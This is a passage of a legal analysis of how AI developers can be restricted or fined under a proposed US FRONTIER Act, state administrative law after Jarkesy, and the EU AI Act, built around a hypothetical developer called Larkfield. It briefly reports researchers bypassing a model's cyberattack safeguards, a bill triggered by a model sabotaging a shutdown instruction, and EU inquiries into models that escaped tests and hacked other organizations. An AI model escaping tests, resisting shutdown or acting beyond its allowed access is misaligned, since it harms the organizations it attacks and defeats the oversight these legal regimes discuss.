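Critics of emergency powers can point to the June shutdown. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The order followed reports that researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same.

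The Atlantic Council wants Congress to set a clear public process for such restrictions. Section 8 would provide much of that process, with written reasons, deadlines, a hearing and published final orders. It would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could try to avoid Section 8 by citing a different reason, such as ordinary export control.

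It is also unclear whether Anthropic's reply would work under the bill. The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", which seems to favor a company whose rivals offer the same help. But a separate exception for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use a shutdown power to stop a cyber intrusion immediately and "far more likely" to misuse it. He was discussing a different House bill, which would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security and set fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The June shutdown supports his concern about misuse more than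 his doubts about speed, since Anthropic withdrew its models the same evening.

That rival bill ties orders to events, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or unintended AI conduct causing at least ten deaths, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. It also requires a proportionate response. Tying orders to events would make the bill easier for courts to apply, because a court can check whether an event happened more easily than whether a risk existed. But if officials had to wait for such an event, they might be unable to stop Larkfield's model before someone used it to make a pathogen.

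Section 8 may still change. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November and had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes changes concerning state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build new models, but none concerning emergency orders.

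## State agencies and state courts

New York's DIGIT will be able to fine Larkfield without a jury for a missing disclosure statement, because the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states. State constitutions have their own jury clauses, but since *Jarkesy*, appeals courts in Vermont, Arizona, Pennsylvania, New York and Delaware have refused to require a jury when a state agency seeks penalties. Two of those rulings are under review in their states' highest courts.

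### Why *Jarkesy* stops at the state line

The Supreme Court held in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railroad Co. v. Bombolis* (1916) that the Seventh Amendment governs only federal courts, even when a state court hears a claim that Congress created. The case concerned a Minnesota law that let civil juries reach a verdict by a five-sixths vote after 12 hours of deliberation. Federal juries had to be unanimous at the time.

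The Court has since applied most of the Bill of Rights to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, but not the right to a civil jury. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2025), in *Thomas v. Humboldt County*, wrote that *Bombolis* "warrants a second look" because it creates a "two-tiered system of justice". He noted that perhaps 97 percent of Americans lived in states that guaranteed civil juries when the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment. The Court declined to hear the case, which concerned a California county's cannabis fines, and Gorsuch agreed that it was a poor one for reconsidering the rule.

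Overruling *Bombolis* might not end state agency penalties. *Notice & Comment* points out that Article III, which requires certain federal cases to go to independent judges, would still not apply to the states. If the jury right applies only to cases that must be heard in court, a state agency could still decide penalty cases. If the right depends on the type of claim, as *Granfinanciera* suggests, the state would have to provide a jury.

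Until then, the answer depends on each state's law. The table is based on the assumption that California and Illinois had given an agency the power to fine Larkfield.

| State | Can an agency impose a penalty without a jury? | How does a court review its findings? | How far does the court defer on law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Yes, for breach of a regulatory scheme | Substantial evidence | On technical terms, but not on ordinary statutory reading |
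| California | Probably, if courts can review the penalty | Usually substantial evidence, sometimes the judge's independent judgment | The agency's view can persuade but does not bind |
| Illinois | Probably, if the duty was unknown at common law | Manifest weight of the evidence | Substantial weight for a reasonable reading of an unclear statute |

### New York: a late filing from notice to review

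Suppose DIGIT believes Larkfield filed its disclosure statement 60 days late and proposes a $60,000 penalty. Larkfield says it filed 20 days late and owes $20,000.

Because section 1428 requires notice and a hearing, New York's State Administrative Procedure Act probably supplies the procedure. The notice must give the time and place of the hearing, the legal authority for it, the provisions at issue and a plain statement of the facts. An impartial hearing officer presides, and DIGIT has the burden of proof. Larkfield may call witnesses and cross-examine DIGIT's.

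It is less clear how strong DIGIT's proof must be. The state act requires decisions to rest on substantial evidence, and New York agencies have sometimes used that as the standard of proof at the hearing. Federal agencies may not do so under *Steadman*. In *Miller v. DeBuono* (1997), New York's highest court held that due process required a preponderance of the evidence before the state could list a nurse's aide as an abuser of patients, because the listing would deprive her of her livelihood. A $60,000 fine would not put Larkfield out of business, so DIGIT could argue for the lower standard, but using a preponderance would be safer.

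At the hearing, Larkfield's compliance officer testifies that she submitted the form on day 20 and saw a confirmation page. DIGIT's portal log shows that she opened the form that day but submitted it on day 60. The hearing officer accepts the log as accurate, and DIGIT orders Larkfield to pay $60,000.

Larkfield then has four months to challenge the order under Article 78 of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules, which governs most suits against state agencies. It files in the Supreme Court, which in New York is a trial court. If the dispute is about the evidence from a legally required hearing, the trial court transfers the case to the Appellate Division, an intermediate appeals court. The judges work from DIGIT's record and hear no witnesses. Filing does not suspend the penalty, but the court can.

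The court applies the substantial-evidence test from *300 Gramatan Avenue Associates v. State Division of Human Rights* (1978), which is much like the federal one. The log easily satisfies that test. Larkfield would have a better case if other companies had reported that the portal lost their forms and the hearing officer had refused to hear that evidence.

Larkfield could also challenge the size of the penalty. Under *Pell v. Board of Education* (1974), a New York court sets aside a sanction only if it is so disproportionate to the offense that it is "shocking to one's sense of fairness". The challenge would fail because the legislature fixed the daily amount, and $60,000 is about 0.01 percent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that has to register. *Pell* would matter more if New York let DIGIT choose penalties from a wide range.

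Under *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Co.* (1980), New York courts defer to an agency's interpretation of a statutory term when it calls for the agency's specialized knowledge, but not when it requires only ordinary statutory reading. A court would therefore decide for itself whether section 1428's undefined phrase "large frontier model" lets Larkfield escape the fine. It might defer to DIGIT on whether a change to a model was one of the "material modifications" whose computing counts toward the statutory threshold.

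### The New York jury dispute

New York's constitution preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of cases that historically had one. In *Ball v New York State Dept. of Health*, the state's health department accused Justin Ball, an emergency medical technician, of abusing and neglecting a patient, and sought to fine him and take away his license. In an April ruling, trial judge Thomas Marcelle (2025) went beyond the state constitution and held that the federal Seventh Amendment applies to the states through due process and entitled Ball to a jury. The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Bombolis*, which only the U.S. Supreme Court can overrule.

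The department appealed, and Justice McShan wrote the opinion for the Appellate Division's Third Department in *Ball v New York State Dept. of Health* (2026). Ball had compared his case to a tort suit, in which a jury would traditionally decide whether he had injured someone. According to New York Appellate Digest, the court answered that the case was based on the statutes regulating his professional license and that the remedies were tied to those statutes.

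That reasoning favors DIGIT even more strongly, because no tort resembles failing to register. It would help DIGIT less if New York later let the agency penalize false statements about safety, because Larkfield could compare those to fraud. If the attorney general sued under section 1427, Larkfield could probably demand a jury under a state procedural statute that covers suits seeking only money.

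### California: agency penalties and lawsuits

In *McHugh v. Santa Monica Rent Control Board* (1989), landlords challenged a local board that could order them to repay excess rent and pay triple damages. The California Supreme Court held that an agency may decide such disputes if doing so is reasonably necessary for its regulatory work and courts keep the final say through review. It also held that a valid agency proceeding needs no jury. But the court struck down the board's power to award triple damages, reasoning that large punitive awards increase the risk of arbitrary results.

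A California agency could probably fine AI developers $1,000 a day under *McHugh*. The power to impose $1 million for a single violation would be harder to defend, although a clear cap and a list of factors to consider would help. California already lets its financial regulator impose administrative penalties for willful securities violations, separately from its power to sue, as JD Supra's *Does Jarkesy Negate Administrative Penalties Under The California Corporate Securities Law?* explains.

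Much of this is hypothetical under SB 53, which relies on lawsuits by the attorney general. The practical question is whether Larkfield would get a jury in such a lawsuit. The leading case is *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), in which prosecutors sought penalties and an injunction against a company that marketed a mortgage-payment plan. An appeals court had ruled in 2018 that the company had a right to a jury. According to Allen Matkins' *Why The Right To A Jury Trial May Depend On The Year* (2018), the court thought the only real difference between the federal and state tests was that federal courts look to the common law of 1791 and California courts to that of 1850.

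The California Supreme Court reversed and did not follow *Tull*. It held that suits under the state's unfair-competition and false-advertising laws are mainly equitable, even when the government seeks penalties, because judges must apply broad standards of fairness and have wide discretion over remedies.

Larkfield could argue that SB 53 is different. The court limited its ruling to the two consumer laws, and SB 53 imposes only monetary penalties for specific failures, such as missing a reporting deadline. The attorney general would reply that the judge must still tailor the penalty to the severity of the violation. Larkfield has the better argument on Count 3, the late report, which depends on a date. But when an agency imposes the penalty, Count 3 is Larkfield's weakest claim to a jury under the federal test. If the attorney general added a claim under the unfair-competition law, Larkfield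 would have no right to a jury on that claim.

### Independent judgment and *Yamaha*

California courts sometimes review an agency's findings more closely than federal courts do. When an agency takes away a "fundamental vested right", such as a doctor's license, the trial judge reweighs the evidence and exercises independent judgment. Under *Fukuda v. City of Angels* (1999), the judge starts with a strong presumption that the agency was right, but need not accept a finding merely because it was reasonable.

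A federal court would have to accept the under secretary's decision to believe the nurse who says she told Larkfield about an injury on day 6. A California judge using independent judgment could believe the Larkfield employee instead. But California courts generally apply the substantial-evidence test to purely economic losses, so a fine would rarely receive this closer review. A company would have a stronger claim to independent review if the agency revoked the company's license.

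On questions of law, the California Supreme Court took a position close to *Loper Bright* 26 years earlier, in *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha had given away musical instruments for promotion, and the tax board relied on a summary of its own legal advice to claim that the company owed tax on them. The court held that such an interpretation can persuade a court but does not bind it, and that its weight depends on factors much like those in *Skidmore*. Courts give much more weight to a regulation that an agency adopts under power delegated by the legislature.

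*Yamaha* could still matter in an SB 53 lawsuit. If California's Office of Emergency Services published guidance on when a developer "discovers" an incident, the trial judge could consider that guidance while deciding independently whether Larkfield's report was late.

### Illinois: three standards of review

Illinois's constitution preserves the right to a jury trial "as heretofore enjoyed", and its courts have generally read this as not covering statutory proceedings that were unknown at common law. An Illinois agency could therefore probably fine Larkfield for a late incident report without a jury. A fine for the false statement would be easier to challenge because that violation resembles common-law fraud.

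The state's Administrative Review Law would govern review if the statute creating the penalty adopted it. Larkfield would then have 35 days to file, compared with four months in New York. The court would presume the agency's findings of fact to be correct and hear no new evidence. It would overturn a finding only if the finding was against the manifest weight of the evidence, meaning that the opposite conclusion was clearly evident.

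Illinois courts use a separate test to review how an agency applied a legal standard to settled facts, an area where federal law is unclear. Under *AFM Messenger Service v. Department of Employment Security* (2001), a court reverses such a decision if the record leaves it with a firm conviction that the agency made a mistake. In Count 1, if the parties agreed on how Larkfield's two models differed, the court would use this test to review the agency's decision on whether testing the earlier version satisfied the framework.

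Illinois courts decide pure questions of law for themselves but have traditionally given substantial weight to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright* does not forbid this deference, because it rests on the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which does not bind state agencies. A developer's argument about an unclear word might therefore fail in Illinois even though it would succeed in California.

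### Other state courts since *Jarkesy*

State courts have reached the same result by different routes. Vermont's utility commission fined a solar developer $5,000 for clearing trees without a certificate. Chief Justice Paul Reiber (2024), in *In re Investigation Pursuant to 30 V.S.A. Sec. 30 & 209*, applied a state test that, like *Jarkesy*, looks mainly at the remedy. But the Vermont Supreme Court considered the penalty equitable, because the factors for setting it were chiefly meant to protect the public and prevent unjust enrichment. That label is debatable, since the commission had justified the amount partly by its deterrent effect. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case, as Rodriguez (2025) reported in *High Court Passes On Solar Project Fine Levied Without Jury*.

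Delaware courts instead examine the claim. In *Swan Energy* (2026), the state accused a company of securities fraud and of selling unregistered securities. The lower court found the fraud claim too different from common-law fraud because the state did not have to prove that investors relied on the lies or, under some provisions, that the company intended to deceive them. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in July, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Impact of 'Jarkesy'* (2026). Count 2 would probably fail the same test, because New York's RAISE Act does not require anyone to rely on a false safety statement.

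In Arizona, Judge James Morse relied on the state constitution in *EFG America, LLC v. Arizona Corporation Commission* (2025) and did not compare the claim with fraud. The constitution lets the commission impose fines of up to $5,000 per violation, and that provision does not mention a jury, although others do. An AI regulator created by an ordinary statute could not rely on that reasoning. The Arizona Supreme Court agreed in November 2025 to hear the case, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the company. The court was still considering both state and federal jury arguments when the Delaware court ruled, according to Sidley Austin's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Jarkesy-Based Jury Trial Challenge*.

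The Pennsylvania case involves more money: the state's banking and securities department ordered Goldata, a financial company, and others to pay $931,000 for 133 violations, an average of $7,000 each. An appeals court upheld the order in December 2025, reasoning that the legislature may deny jury trials in new statutory proceedings. *Brief of Amici Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States*, filed in the state's highest court, argues that juries heard government suits for statutory penalties in 1790, when Pennsylvania adopted the current wording of its jury clause. If the court accepts that history, the right to a jury could cover even penalties for filing a report late, a violation with no counterpart in fraud or negligence.

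Some states may offer jury trials before courts require them to. Three lawyers writing in Law360 (2026) advise legislators to make a jury at least an option for claims that resemble common-law suits, so that a later ruling does not make a whole scheme unenforceable.

### Due process and federal preemption

A state agency must still satisfy federal due process, including fair notice and the limits on bias in *Withrow*, a case about a state board. The ban on excessive fines also applies. In the Humboldt County case, the Ninth Circuit rejected the residents' jury claim but ruled for them on excessive fines, according to Courthouse News.

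Larkfield might object that DIGIT's funding makes it biased. Large developers pay the office's running costs, and DIGIT decides whether a developer has paid its share. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a mayor could not try traffic cases when the fines supplied much of the village's budget. DIGIT would answer that the payments only cover its costs and that its hearing officers earn the same whoever wins. The objection would be stronger if the office also kept the daily penalties, a point that section 1428 leaves open.

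*Axon* allows early challenges to the structure of federal agencies, but federal courts usually refuse to interrupt a state's enforcement proceeding once it has begun. The Supreme Court applied that rule to a state agency in *Ohio Civil Rights Commission v. Dayton Christian Schools* (1986). If the state had already begun proceedings, Larkfield would normally have to raise its constitutional arguments in the Article 78 case and then appeal through the state courts.

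Congress could make these disputes irrelevant by preempting the state laws, or overriding them with federal law. The FRONTIER Act would do this in part. Congress would need to specify whether states could finish cases about earlier violations. Otherwise, Larkfield could argue that a ban on enforcing state AI laws ended even a case already before a judge.

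## How the European Union fines AI developers

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine Larkfield up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover without suing it or convincing a jury. For a developer earning $20 billion a year, the maximum is $600 million, three times the penalty needed in the earlier calculation to deter a developer from skipping the test. The procedure is a version of route (b), because the Commission investigates the company, decides whether it broke the law and issues a binding order. Larkfield can then challenge the fine in the EU's General Court, whose judges can cancel, lower or raise it.

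### What Article 101 punishes

The power comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The text in the European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that:

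- breaks the Act's rules on these models;
- fails to answer a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, such as reducing a risk;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. New York's RAISE Act requires neither for a skipped test, but negligence may be easy to show under EU law. In competition cases, EU courts find negligence when a company could not have been unaware that its conduct restricted competition, even if it thought the conduct was legal. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data-protection case, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that an authority can fine a company for a negligent breach even if its managers did not know about it. If the same rule applied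 to AI, the Commission could largely avoid the American dispute over whether a company knows everything its employees know between them.

The €15 million figure is the higher one for any company with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €50 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to 30 percent of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. For larger companies, the cap rises with turnover. In competition cases, the preceding year is the one before the Commission's decision. On that approach, if Larkfield's turnover doubled during the investigation, its maximum fine would double too.

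The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the company has made, when it sets a fine. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* notes that these criteria are less detailed than those for fines over AI systems, which makes the amounts harder to predict. The cap doesn't rise with the duration of the breach, so Larkfield's maximum fine would be the same whether it broke the law once or on 180 separate days.

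Developers' duties under the Act began on August 2, 2025, but Article 101 applied only from August 2, 2026, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 amendments published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, left Article 101 unchanged.

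### Fines for products built on models

The AI Act treats a model separately from an AI system, which is a product such as a chatbot that uses a model. Article 99 sets the maximum fines for breaches involving systems and leaves much of the enforcement to the member states:

- €35 million or 7 percent of turnover for banned practices, such as harmful manipulation;
- €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches;
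- €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving the authorities misleading information.

The higher figure normally applies, but the lower one applies to small companies. The 2026 amendments extended part of that concession to somewhat larger companies. Article 101 has no such concession. Article 99 lets each country decide whether an authority or a court imposes the fine.

The amendments moved some of the most important cases from national authorities to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. With some exceptions, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It would therefore regulate both Larkfield's model and its chatbot, and could fine Larkfield up to the Article 99 limits over the chatbot.

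The Commission can also impose daily payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover to force a company to cooperate. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day. Article 101 mentions similar payments for model providers but neither sets a rate nor clearly grants the power to impose them. A developer that refused access to its model could argue that the Commission may fine it but not impose daily payments.

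### From the first request to the decision

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure for fining model providers. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Most cases should start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" and describes as the AI Office's first choice. If they fail, the Commission can send a formal request for information. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn about fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Larkfield might have to hand over its test logs and explain why it thought the earlier version was similar enough.

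The Commission can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the weights and source code, and as much access as Larkfield's own employees have. It can make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The EU rules let the Commission decide how much access it needs, whereas an American judge might let Larkfield keep the model on its own machines and share only the results.

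In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. It needs initial evidence that the company broke the AI Act, as well as a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophic risk but doesn't require a breach, so it could cover a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

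If the Commission formally opens a case against Larkfield and still wants to fine it after investigating, these steps follow.

1. **Preliminary findings.** The Commission tells Larkfield what it thinks the company did wrong.
2. **Access to the file.** Larkfield receives the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the accessible file without redactions, but may not share it with Larkfield's staff. The Commission's internal documents stay closed.
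3. **Reply.** Larkfield has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages. Evidence attached to the reply doesn't count toward the limit, and the company can ask for more time.
4. **Decision.** The Commission fines Larkfield or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, Larkfield misled it.

The rules do not provide for an oral hearing, although companies can request one in EU competition cases. Larkfield would therefore have no right to cross-examine the Commission's expert, whereas it could do so in a formal American agency hearing. The EU procedure also has no administrative law judge. The objection that one body investigates, prosecutes and judges applies at least as strongly to the Commission as to the SEC.

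The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, starting from the day of the breach or, if the breach is continuing, the day it ends. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. If Larkfield's breach ended in January 2027 and the Commission requested documents in March 2028, the deadline would move from January 2032 to March 2033. Later steps could extend it to January 2037.

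### The first investigations

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. It asked leading developers about safety, security and outside evaluations, Mondaq reports. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and hacked other organizations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not opened a case by December 6, when Stanciuc (2026) reported on the investigations in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

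Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which favors the companies. But it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from their "development". The Commission could argue that this duty covers internal tests, at least for models that a company has released. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

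The Commission could also have trouble fining OpenAI for its models' hack of Hugging Face, which happened in July 2026, before Article 101 began to apply on August 2. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one in force at the time of the offense. If the courts treated these fines as criminal for that purpose, the Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued after August 2, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company never corrected.

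### Larkfield's three counts under EU law

Larkfield's model would fall under the Act's strictest rules, which apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

**Count 1, the skipped test,** is the Commission's best case, but the charge would differ from New York's. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate these models using methods that reflect the state of the art, but it does not directly punish a company for breaking its own framework. The broken promise would help show that Larkfield knew a final test was necessary. Larkfield could still win if it showed that testing the earlier version was good enough.

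**Count 2, the false public statement,** fits Article 101 poorly, because the clause on misleading information covers what a company tells the Commission in response to a request. If Larkfield repeated the claim in its reply to the Commission, it could face a fine for that. The Act also requires technical documentation to include evaluation results, so the Commission might charge Larkfield with keeping false documentation.

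The outcome of **Count 3, the late incident report,** would depend on how badly someone was hurt. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Even if Larkfield knew everything on day 0, its report on day 13 would be on time for an injury and three days late for a death. Missing the code's deadline is not itself a breach of the Act, but following the code helps a company show that it complied with the Act.

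### What the court can change

Larkfield would have two months and ten days to challenge a fine in the General Court. Suing does not suspend the fine, but EU budget rules let a company provide a financial guarantee instead of paying while the case continues. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

The General Court can uphold or cancel the Commission's finding that a company broke the law, but it cannot replace that finding with its own. It has more power over the amount of the fine, where it has what EU law calls unlimited jurisdiction and can substitute its own figure even if the Commission made no legal error. In *Galp Energía* (2016), the Court of Justice confirmed that this wider power covers only the amount.

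EU judges use their power to change fines. In December 2025 the General Court cut a €376 million competition fine on the chipmaker Intel to about €237 million. Increases are rare, but in 2007 the court raised a fine on the chemical company BASF by about €54,000, to €35.02 million.

The Commission would have to prove Larkfield's breach. The AI Act has no clause on the burden of proof, but EU courts apply the presumption of innocence to competition fines and would probably apply it to AI Act fines too. In *Dresdner Bank v Commission* (2006), a case about German banks' charges for exchanging currency, an EU court held that judges must give the company the benefit of any remaining doubt about the infringement.

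### How closely judges examine technical evidence

The leading case on the depth of review is *KME Germany v Commission* (2011). The Commission had fined KME, a maker of copper tubes, about €40 million for its part in a cartel. KME complained that the General Court had deferred too much to the Commission.

The Court of Justice held that judges may not cite the Commission's discretion to avoid an in-depth review of the law and the facts. They must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusions. But judges do not reinvestigate the case. With few exceptions, the company must raise its own objections and provide evidence for them.

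KME still lost, because the Court of Justice concluded that the General Court had examined the case fully, even though the General Court had repeatedly referred to the Commission's wide discretion. Critics can therefore read the judgment as setting a strict rule that the Court of Justice applied leniently.

How closely EU courts review the Commission's decisions can vary. In *Microsoft v Commission* (2007), the General Court upheld a €497 million fine, partly for withholding technical information that rivals needed to make compatible software. The court said it would generally overturn a complex technical assessment only for a clear error, but would still check the underlying evidence.

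Intel was more successful in challenging an earlier €1.06 billion fine for giving computer makers allegedly illegal discounts. The Commission had used an economic test to argue that the discounts could shut out an equally efficient competitor. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014 without fully examining Intel's criticism of the test. The Court of Justice sent the case back, and in 2022 the General Court found several errors in the Commission's analysis and canceled the fine. The Court of Justice confirmed that result in 2024, 15 years after the original decision.

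Larkfield could learn from *Intel* that challenging the Commission's specific calculations works better than complaining generally about its judgment. In the earlier example of 12 dangerous answers in 200 attempts, Larkfield could persuade the judges that the evidence didn't support the decision by proving that 4 of those answers were harmless, or that the tester had switched off a safeguard. If experts merely disagreed about how similar two versions of a model must be, the judges would probably accept the Commission's view.

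### *Menarini* and its critics

In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's courts, considered whether an agency may impose such fines. Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini €6 million for fixing the prices of diabetes tests. The company argued that no court with full power to review the fine had heard its case.

The court decided that the fine was criminal under the European Convention on Human Rights, because it was severe and meant to punish and deter. In *Jarkesy*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on the same two purposes when it required a jury. But the European court held that an agency may impose a criminal fine if the company can then go to a court with "full jurisdiction", which can overturn the decision on both facts and law. It ruled six to one that the Italian courts had met this standard, because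 they had examined the evidence and checked that the fine was proportionate.

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque objected in his dissent that the Italian courts could check the authority's technical assessments but could not replace them with their own, so the authority made the final decision on the hardest questions. The same objection applies to *Microsoft*, because a court that looks only for clear errors does not seem to have full jurisdiction over the technical facts.

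Defenders of the system can point to *KME* and *Intel*, which show that judges may examine complicated evidence closely. The EFTA Court, which hears cases involving Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, went further in *Posten Norge* (2012). It refused to limit its review of a competition fine to clear errors, because such a fine is criminal in nature.

The objection could be stronger for AI than for cartels, because judges have decades of experience with emails about price-fixing but almost none with tests for dangerous capabilities. The General Court can appoint its own expert, though it rarely does. Without one, it might struggle to question the Commission's account of a model.

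The EU is not a party to the Convention, so Larkfield could not take the Commission directly to the human rights court. But it could rely on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees similar protection and binds the EU's own courts.

### Who has the last word on the facts

In the EU, the General Court makes the final decision on most questions of fact, whereas in the United States a jury does or, where no jury is required, largely the agency.

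| Question | U.S. agency penalty | U.S. civil action | EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides what happened? | The agency | The jury | The Commission |
| What if the reviewing judges doubt that finding? | They uphold it if it is reasonable | They rarely disturb the verdict | They must give the company the benefit of the doubt |
| Who settles a close technical dispute? | Mostly the agency | The jury, after hearing both sides' experts | Often the Commission |
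| Can a court set a new amount? | Rarely | Yes, the judge normally sets it | Yes, higher or lower |

Suppose the person hurt in Larkfield's incident died, and the parties dispute under Count 3 when the company found out. A nurse says she told Larkfield on day 2, which would make the report on day 13 one day late under the EU code. A Larkfield employee says the company first heard on day 11. The Commission believes the nurse, but the judges on review can't tell who is right. The General Court would have to cancel the Commission's finding, whereas an American appeals court would have to uphold an agency that believed her.

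On Count 1, the EU judges might be just as unsure whether testing the earlier version was enough. If they treated that question as a complex technical assessment, Larkfield would have to show a clear error, so it might lose despite the judges' doubt.
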